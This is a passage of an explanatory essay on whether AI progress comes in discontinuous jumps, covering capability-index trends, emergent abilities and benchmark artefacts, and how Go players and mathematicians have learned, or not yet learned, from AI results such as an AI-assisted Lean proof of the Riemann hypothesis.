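AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, applied this method to 38 trends in the history of technology, such as building heights and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) counts a jump as substantial if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend, and as large if it is at least a hundred years ahead. The researchers found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. In many cases the earlier data were too patchy to be sure of the trend, so a researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear break. Only 14 jumps, from ten events, were both large and clear.

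Nuclear weapons were one of the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which put them some 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend.

About 1.4% of new results in these trends were large, clear jumps. The base rate for technology is probably lower, because AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps. Neither of the two AI trends in the sample had a jump of even ten years. The best chess programs improved so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a result four years ahead of the trend as eye-catching. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

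Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress, and someone who looks only at the size of the jump may miss the more important change in rate.

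### From GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many AI tests into one score for each model. The scale is arbitrary. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the index, explains that Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that five-point lead equals a little over four months of progress.

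OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, 67 days later. Progress between the two models was twice as fast as the trend, so Claude Fable 5.2 arrived about two months early. That is far short of AI Impacts' threshold of ten years, which would take a jump of 140 points. Only about 120 points separate Claude Fable 5.2 from StableLM, one of the weakest models of spring 2023. For a field this young, a threshold of one year, or 14 points, would be more useful.

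The result depends heavily on the choice of trend line, as the table shows.

| Comparison for Claude Fable 5.2 | Points | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|
| With GPT-6 Astra, at 14 points a year | 5 | 2 months |
| With GPT-6 Astra, at the earlier 6 points a year | 5 | 8 months |
| With the trend line for reasoning models | 6 | 5 months |
| With the trend line for earlier models, extended to November 2026 | 28 | More than 4 years |

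The third comparison gives a longer lead than the first because GPT-6 Astra was above the trend line. Epoch AI's trend for mid-November was about 168, and it gave a 90% probability that the next record model would score between 164.5 and 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 scored just below the top of that range, so its result is strong but not a clear break from the trend.

Even the five months may be too long. Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and tests, which can move earlier scores by a few points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model a score of 166 rather than 169. Epoch AI calculated the trend line from data it downloaded on 1 September, so the comparison is between a new score and an old line. If refitting also raised the line by three points, Claude Fable 5.2 was only about two and a half months ahead of it. The scores are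 also uncertain. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5, released in June, was more than six points wide.

Although GPT-6 Astra had a new whole version number, it was a smaller step than Claude Fable 5.2. In Lee's figures, it scored two points higher than the best earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, and two points is about seven weeks of progress.

### When the trend itself changes

The clearest break in the index came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning model. On that day, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above its line for other models, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. The rate then rose from 6 points a year to 14. Over two years, the faster rate added far more than the initial jump did, much as in the historical trends.

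Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether this acceleration is real. It fits eight kinds of curve to the early data from four measures of AI ability, checks how well each curve predicts the following months, then adds another result and repeats the test. On three of the measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score), the best predictor is a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several curves that bend steadily upwards do nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress changed pace once or is still accelerating.

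The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not how companies have been training them. It also had few early results, so the researchers might have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did show one rely mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answers and companies can train models on the marks. Progress in history or law may not have accelerated as much.

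The date of the break is also a judgment. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put it in April 2024 and found gains of about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. The step to Claude Fable 5.2 would equal four months of progress at the later rate and seven and a half at the earlier one.

The choice of curve can matter even more. The *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against exponential growth in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years early. But the warships' growth was better fitted by a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date, in this case in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship sizes did not keep following the hyperbola, and Grace's impression is that nobody built a bigger ship than the *Great Eastern* for forty years. Epoch AI included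 a hyperbola among the eight curves it tried, and a good fit to past AI scores would be equally poor evidence that scores are about to rise without limit.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that extending the current trend may be the best forecast even if language models stop improving, because companies would soon find another method and progress would continue at the same rate. It is plausible that companies would soon find another method, since they have plenty of money and ideas to try. But the last change of method increased the rate. Extending the old trend from 2024 would have predicted a best score of about 146 for November 2026, which is 28 points too low.

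### The dispute over emergent abilities

An earlier argument about jumps concerned model size. Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, called an ability "emergent" if small models lacked it and larger ones had it (*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2022). Small versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic. Accuracy rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted this rise.

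Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied a year later in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most such jumps came from how the tests were scored. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets most of the digits right still scores zero. When they gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that seemed to emerge.

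If a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets all of them right with probability p²⁰, assuming that errors are independent and the model never corrects one. The last column of the table shows the chance that at least one of five separate attempts succeeds.

| Accuracy per step | All 20 steps right | At least one success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 6% |
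| 85% | 4% | 18% |
| 90% | 12% | 48% |
| 95% | 36% | 89% |

If a task has 20 independent steps that must all be correct, raising accuracy on each step from 80% to 85% adds about three percentage points to the task's success rate, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds about 24. Steady progress on single steps therefore appears as a jump when researchers measure finished tasks.

Both are right about what they measured. Users usually care about the finished task: someone who wants an AI system to fill in a tax return has little use for one that gets most of the boxes right. The last column matters when answers are easy to check, as mathematical proofs are, because a user can run the model five times and keep the answer that passes.

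Thresholds of this kind have produced jumps before. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, close to the speed of the fastest ocean liners, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes improved gradually in speed and range for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1919 one finally had the range to cross, and it did so about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace points out that someone who had followed the separate trends might have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles in 1957. Similarly, someone who knows a model's accuracy per step can estimate when it will start to finish long tasks.

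*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes a stronger claim, that thresholds leave people little time to react. Its example is that our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to go the rest of the way. But this measures distance travelled, which stayed near zero while people were developing metalworking, physics and rockets. Someone tracking rockets would have had at least a decade's warning.

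The simple model of 20 independent steps leaves out the effect of earlier mistakes on later steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave language models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained earlier ones. Larger models still showed this effect, but reasoning largely removed it. A change of method can therefore improve results on long tasks by more than its effect on a single step would suggest.

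In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues found another source of jumps by training the same small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, a few runs learned the skill and the others failed, with little in between. The share of runs that succeeded rose smoothly with model size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump. Companies can rarely afford to train their largest models more than once, so luck may explain part of the difference between two generations.

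Epoch AI's report of April 2026 shows that the way answers are marked cannot explain every break. Its mathematics score estimates each model's ability from the difficulty of the questions the model answers. This removes much of the distortion that Schaeffer and colleagues described, but the 2024 break still appears in the score.

### Jumps in a single field

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, raised the record on Epoch AI's index by only 0.8 points, about three weeks of progress. But on APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering, it scored 65.5%, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 45.3%. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) calls this the largest jump between consecutive leading models that the company has recorded on the test. Each score has a margin of error of about six points, too small to explain the difference.

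An index that covers many fields dilutes a jump in one of them. In a plain average of ten fields, a rise of 30 points in one adds three points to the total. A gain in one field can also be offset by a weaker result in another. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A mathematician and a programmer could reasonably disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra was a leap.

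A single test can make steady progress look like a jump. In the statistical model behind Epoch AI's mathematics score, the chance of a correct answer rises along an S-curve as an AI model's ability increases relative to the question's difficulty. If every question on a test is equally hard and a model's ability rises by one unit every three months, its score might go from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69% and 86% within a year. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a similar rise among Anthropic's models, from under 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 88% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 came out between them and scored about 75%, so scores across the field rose less abruptly than Anthropic's alone.

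A test also stops being useful when models get nearly everything right. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, so its successor can gain at most 2.4 points, even if it is ten times better at mathematics.

People who look for a jump across many tests will usually find one. If a new model has a 5% chance of an unusually large gain on any one test, the chance of at least one such gain across a hundred independent tests is over 99%. A developer can then put that test at the top of its announcement. Choosing the test before the release prevents this.

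Different indexes can disagree too. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index in November, but the model was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including these two, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. A pass mark like this can hide progress as easily as exaggerate it, because a model just below the mark fails along with one far below it.

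### How release dates create steps

Steady progress can look like a leap to people who skip several releases. GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, for example, was almost exactly on the trend line. Someone who had been using GPT-4o, which scored 129 when it appeared in May 2024, gained 21 points at once, or about a year and a half of progress. Someone who had been using o3 since April gained three points. These two users could have had very different opinions of GPT-5 because of what they had used before.

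Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, because when each model is one point on a chart, a period with many releases has more influence on the trend. Epoch AI corrected for this by also estimating the best score for every day, drawing a straight line between one record and the next, and still found the acceleration.

Companies now release models so often that many improvements are hard to notice. Artificial Analysis describes Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, as a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon. Even a record-setting model may make little difference to most people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, expects Claude Fable 5.2 to be no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for ordinary purposes, but recommends Fable for very difficult, long or complex tasks.

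### What the scores leave out

All these measurements are of models, so they cannot show whether people understand more. People's understanding could grow even without a new model, for example if a teacher found a much better way to use last year's. To apply AI Impacts' method to understanding, researchers would need a long series of results from people who explained ideas and solved new problems without AI, and none of the group's 38 trends is similar to that.

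The printing press shows how much the choice of measure matters. AI Impacts found that book production in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it. This is clearer evidence of faster growth than of a jump. But even a perfect count of books would not measure how many people read them or what they understood.

The discovery that changed physicists' understanding of high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at unusually warm temperatures, came before the large jump in the temperature record. Physicists had taken the leading theory to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, though few had expected this in ceramics. Grace considers the discovery surprising mainly for theoretical reasons, since it was not far above the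 trend in temperatures. A year later, when physicists already knew that ceramics could break the old record, a related ceramic reached more than 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend.

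## What happened to understanding in Go and mathematics

The moves of professional Go players can show what people have learned, which test scores for models cannot measure. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and for decades computers played it far worse than people did. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Players may not consult a program during a tournament game, so their moves since then show how much they have learned themselves.

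In research mathematics, AI began settling famous open problems only in 2026. Mathematicians can use a result without understanding it, so any effect on understanding is harder to see.

### Go players after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. Each move was scored using KataGo, a program much stronger than any human player, which simulated 10,000 game patterns per move. If KataGo's top-rated move would give a player a 55% chance of winning and the player's actual move gives 52%, the actual move scores 97 out of 100 because it is three percentage points worse.

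The quality of play in Go hardly changed for 66 years, then rose steeply after 2016 and 2017. This is an interrupted time series, a comparison of a trend before and after a dated event. Something else that happened at the same time could have caused the rise, but a natural experiment helps address this. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, Go players in the South Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. There were probably few professionals in the army at once, so a small improvement among them might have gone unnoticed.

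According to the same review, Choi and colleagues put the turning point in early 2017, when a free program based on the new methods came out. Move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so saving half a point on each adds up to 15 points by move 60, unless the opponent has improved as much.

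After 66 years of little change, this counts as a discontinuity in human play. But it began about a year after AlphaGo's victory, when players could get a strong program, and it was a single step rather than the start of faster progress. People also remain far behind the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, a rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. By the standard rating formula, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

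Shin and colleagues also recorded the first move at which each game differed from every earlier game in the database. They subtracted that move's number from 60 to get a novelty score. If an earlier game had the same first nine moves in the same order, but none had the same first ten, the score would be 50. Scores tend to drift down over time because a growing database makes more sequences familiar, but they rose sharply after the new programs appeared.

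The table shows how good the novel moves were, in percentage points of winning chances. Other moves from before the new programs count as zero.

| | Before the new programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| First novel move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

A player who tried something new used to lose about 0.6 points on average, and afterwards lost only about 0.1. One likely reason is that players could test an idea against a program at home before risking it in a tournament. Novelty itself may not have made people play better, since more study with programs could have produced both the novelty and the better play.

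### Copying and learning

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. They removed the human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the remaining moves had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, by which point 99% of games have left every known sequence. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. Finally, they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before the change, so that a move copied from such a game would no longer count as novel. This hardly affected the rise in novelty.

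These tests don't entirely rule out copying. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or another program's first choice, and a player could have memorised either. Whole-board positions seldom repeat, but corner patterns often do, so a player can use a memorised corner sequence at move 30 of a game that nobody has played before. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as such a program, and suggests that people copy AI solutions and keep using them.

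The most likely explanation is that players copied many openings and also got better at judging positions they had never seen. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) concludes that observing an AI's reasoning processes seems to improve human decisions. A typical Go program shows its estimated chance of winning for each possible move and the continuation it expects, but it gives no reasons in words, so players have to work those out themselves. This may explain why seeing AlphaGo win in 2016 helped them less than being able to query a similar program in 2017.

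The Go record is fairly good evidence that players can use what they have learned in new positions. It does not show whether they can explain what they learned, because Shin and colleagues studied players' moves and did not ask for their reasons. Their measure may also overrate players somewhat, because KataGo learned the game in much the same way as the programs that players train with. Anyone who comes to favor the same moves as KataGo will score well, even where those moves are mistakes. But the moves favored by programs that beat everyone are probably right much more often than not.

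Some players felt that their whole view of the game had collapsed. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, then the world's top player, after he lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017: "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". That sounds like ontological shock, but the way people play has changed less drastically. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* cites evidence that the new openings look less alien when compared with the game's history. Players have changed many judgments while keeping most of their basic categories. For example, they now invade corners so early that teachers would once have called it a beginner's mistake, but they still explain the move in terms of territory and influence, as their teachers did.

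### From ten test questions to the Riemann hypothesis

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran a challenge called First Proof. They published ten questions from their own research, kept the answers encrypted for about a week, and invited people to try AI systems on the questions. The systems solved some of them. In the same month the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in a few hours a combinatorics problem that he had worked on for several weeks (Jeannot, 2026, *The Industrialization of Research*).

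In May an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points in a set on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides of length 1, for example, include four such pairs. He conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found a family of arrangements with more pairs than his conjecture allows. According to Jeannot, it used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought of applying to this problem.

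OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. It presented ten results found by an early version of GPT-6 Astra, including tighter limits on how densely spheres can fill space in many dimensions and a disproof of a conjecture by Alain Connes about when one mathematical structure uniquely determines another. Finding all ten would have cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's own prices. People then wrote up the solutions with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

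On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The problem is to determine whether the equations for the flow of fluids such as water can break down, for example by producing infinite speeds in a finite time. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on closely related equations, called the result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026), referring to the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997.

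OpenAI's October release was much larger. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) counts 372 results in 719 documents. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the science magazine *Quanta* counted 377 and reported that most came from a single prompt.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude for months to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have long had a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number, and the hypothesis puts a much tighter limit on how far off that estimate can be. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

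Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had confirmed that the code proved the right statement, and several independently written programs had accepted the proof. Two of those programs have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof.

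No readable written version of the proof exists. Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Reading it at 50 pages a day, 250 days a year, would take 20 years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

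### What mathematicians have learned so far

The Erdős disproof has had the most time to influence other work. OpenAI lists five papers that it counts as following from the disproof, all written within about three months. In one of them, Thomas Bloom, Will Sawin and two colleagues show that the well-known sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers.

The conjecture is, roughly, that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. Adding every pair of numbers in {1, 2, 3, 4}, including each number paired with itself, gives 7 different sums, while multiplying the pairs gives 9 different products. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured in 1983 that every large set must have either nearly as many sums or nearly as many products as there are pairs. Many mathematicians had believed this for decades, but Bloom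 and colleagues showed that some sets of real numbers have far fewer of both.

Mathematicians therefore learned from the disproof both the answer to one question and that a belief in a neighbouring area was wrong. This is much better evidence of understanding than praise for the original result, because they had to apply the new knowledge to a problem the model had not been solving. One of the other four papers is about how quickly a computer can find the two points farthest apart in a large set. But the five papers come from a small group of specialists, and one mathematician, Cosmin Pohoata, co-wrote two of them.

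The results on fluids have been easier to explain. On 8 September Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof, made with significant input from AI, that several equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They had spent weeks reworking the arguments. Tao (2026) wrote that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas to him over the phone. The method repeatedly adds small, localised ripples to an existing flow. The fluid's broad, slow motion amplifies each set of ripples exponentially, while the ripples barely affect that motion in return. Each set grows to dominate the flow just in time for the next, finer set to be added.

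A non-specialist can follow that outline, and a specialist can try it on other equations. However, the approach came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Alpöge and Buckmaster extended it with AI. Mathematicians could understand the result quickly partly because they already knew the approach.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results that appeared on 20 November by how "digested" they are. The most digested is a readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down even without an outside force. Next is a proof of the same result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Its strategy is broadly clear, but the paper still needs to be written up properly. The Riemann proof is the least digested. All three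 had passed or could undergo the same kind of computer check, so passing it does not show how well people understand a result.

A written explanation can be misleading. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. A mathematician who carefully studied the written proof would learn something other than what the computer checked.

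### Solving problems and understanding them

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration about AI on 11 September. Tao (2026) reproduces it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object to AI companies using such problems to measure their models.

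第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) reports an argument by 25 Fields medallists that solving problems is a way to reach conceptual understanding and a proxy for measuring it. When people solved a famous problem, they had usually found a new idea. They gave talks about it, argued over it and simplified it until graduate students, and eventually undergraduates, could learn it, which sometimes took decades or even centuries. If a company optimises only for solved problems, the number of solved problems stops being a good measure of understanding. The medallists fear that rapidly producing verdicts of "true" and "false" could destroy the conditions in which ideas develop.

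The medallists also worry about students. A teacher who sets a problem usually knows the answer and wants the student to develop the skills to find it. A student who gets the answer from an AI system misses that practice. The medallists think that even a correct and original idea from AI needs mathematicians to develop it and connect it to the rest of the subject.

Eight days earlier, Tao (2026) had applied a similar argument to the equations of fluid flow. Engineers and weather forecasters do not need to know whether the equations can break down in theory, because they already know from experience how well their calculations work. The problem is valuable mainly for the methods people invent while trying to solve it. Tao feared that a solution mostly generated by AI would spoil the problem as a source of further advances. It is somewhat encouraging that OpenAI's announcement did not stop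 Alpöge and Buckmaster from finding a stronger result (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). But they were already working on these equations, and it is too early to know whether newcomers will still take them up.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took decades and thousands of pages to write, and no single mathematician can fully absorb it. Nguyen thinks a whole community may likewise have to interpret what AI systems produce.

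Nguyen could turn out to be right, because mathematicians can study the proofs later. If each of the 372 October results took one specialist a month to digest, the work would take one person 31 years but a hundred people less than four months. That is manageable if enough people want the job, but mathematicians have traditionally won prizes and posts for proving something first and gained much less from explaining someone else's proof. McBurnett quotes Tao's view that mathematicians should now value "proof digestion" more, including the long search for a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof".

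There may also be fewer people able to digest new proofs. Jeannot warns that if an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions may hire fewer students and buy more computing power. Fewer young mathematicians would then learn enough to do this work, so people could end up understanding less mathematics even as more becomes known.

Huiberts argues that whoever publishes a result should explain it. Mathematicians expect an author to explain what is new, credit earlier ideas and improve on poor explanations, and journals send a paper back if its author doesn't. She argues that OpenAI did none of this properly in October. If companies don't have to follow the same rule, others will have to explain their results for them, often without pay.

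AI could help with this work. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it, according to Torres. Finding an error is much easier than explaining why a theorem is true, but these readers had to find problems in a long, unfamiliar argument.

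In October, Tao (2026) proposed a more direct test in *An experimental AI-math challenge*. He invited people to use AI to explore the reasoning behind a recent proof about Siegel zeroes, which are possible exceptions to a broad form of the Riemann hypothesis. He wanted to improve human understanding rather than replace it. A good outcome would be a shorter argument, or one that students could apply to other problems.

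The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede reject the idea that understanding can come later. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that something counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. By that definition, nobody has yet proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their definition captures what mathematicians usually want from a proof, but redefining the word does not make the hypothesis less certain. It is clearer to say that mathematicians know the hypothesis is true but do not yet understand why.

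### Has AI changed a paradigm?

In a paper from mid-2026, Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, considers it unproven that AI can produce a paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense. He argues that language models recombine what they have learned, whereas special relativity required physicists to abandon their old ideas of space and time. In *Quo Vadis?*, also from mid-2026, Jedlička thinks that recent mathematical results refute the strongest version of the claim that models only recombine. But he thinks current AI systems still depend on people to frame problems and judge the answers. Neither rules out a paradigm-changing discovery by AI.

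Events since then have weakened Jeannot's argument more than his conclusion. If "only recombining" allows a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it is hard to know what it would exclude. Human mathematicians also combine existing tools, and a combination that everyone missed for 80 years is a real discovery. But the major results of 2026 still look like what Kuhn called normal science. The Erdős and sum-product results disproved widely held beliefs without changing what anyone means by a distance or a sum.

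The Riemann proof might be an exception. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, but the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians explaining "the new ideas in this proof". Its 17 million lines could contain a concept as important as any in the subject, and nobody would know until someone recognised it and began using it elsewhere. If that happened, it would be odd to date the change in understanding to November 2026.

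Jeannot proposes a test in which an AI system receives all the scientific data available up to 1905 and has to discover special relativity. The test would be difficult to run because today's models have been trained on many explanations of relativity, and a model trained only on older text would have far less to learn from. The result would also be hard to judge. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already written down many of the right equations by 1905, but physicists credit Einstein with seeing what they implied about time, so a model that produced the equations might have done only as much as Lorentz did.

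### What carries over to other subjects

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to a move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee that astonished experts. The comparison is less helpful for predicting what people will learn than for describing what AI can do, because the two fields reward learning so differently. A Go professional has to play without help, and so can benefit from a program only by learning from it. The professional can also try a move at home and see at once how the program rates it. A mathematician can cite a theorem without knowing why it is true, and a proof checker verifies that each step is valid but doesn't identify which step contains the important idea.

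Most other subjects lack even a reliable way to check results. Jedlička describes a dispute over Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposed treatments for a kind of leukaemia. Its developers presented one suggestion as new, but the chemist Derek Lowe objected that researchers had already investigated that line of treatment. People can therefore disagree about whether an AI system has discovered anything in biology, and in history or law they may never agree on what would settle such a dispute.

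A large jump in capability can also have only a modest effect on a whole science. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does in minutes work that used to take months or years. John Jumper, one of its creators, estimates that it has made structural biology about 5–10% more efficient. He did not base the figure on systematic measurement, but it fits the general pattern that speeding up one step leaves the others as slow as before.

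Checking a discovery in medicine or physics will usually take longer than checking a proof, so new knowledge should arrive less suddenly in those fields. But it may be easier to explain. Doctors might need ten years of trials to confirm what causes a disease, but could then explain it to students in an afternoon. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day to check and may take years to explain. The long delay between knowing a result and understanding it may therefore be partly specific to mathematics.

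The improvement in Go is most likely to recur where people keep practising without AI and soon find out whether they were right. Radiologists could do this if hospitals had them read some scans unaided, then showed them the program's reading and the confirmed diagnosis. If hospitals let the program read every scan instead, patients might do just as well, but the radiologists would have little reason or opportunity to learn from it.

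## Historical records and surveys of changing beliefs

Professional Go players improved within about a year of getting strong programs, but ideas about the origin of species or the positions of the continents have usually spread more slowly. The physicist Max Planck doubted that scientists change their minds much at all. He said that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it (quoted in Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*).

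If Planck was right that a new theory prevails because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it, even a brilliant theory from an AI model would take decades to change a science. In a field where scientists work for 40 years and the same number retire and are replaced each year, a theory that only newcomers accept would take 20 years to reach half the field.

### Evolution

In 1978, Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested Planck's remark against British scientists' acceptance of evolution. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities, the study followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, to 1869. It found that age had no influence on whether they accepted that species evolve.

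A sample of 78 scientists can rule out a strict version of Planck's principle, but not a mild one. If 33 of the 39 younger scientists and only 27 of the 39 older ones had accepted evolution by 1869, nobody could be confident that age mattered, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Scientists who put their opinions in writing may also have differed from those who did not.

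Many biologists had accepted evolution within about ten years of the publication of *On the Origin of Species*, but general agreement on Darwin's explanation, natural selection, took about eighty. Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, wrote in *On the Reception of the Origin of Species* (1887) that "natural selection" had become a household phrase. He thought nobody doubted that the process was important, even if some doubted that it could do everything Darwin claimed. Biologists generally settled that dispute only in the 1930s and 1940s, when they combined natural selection with genetics.

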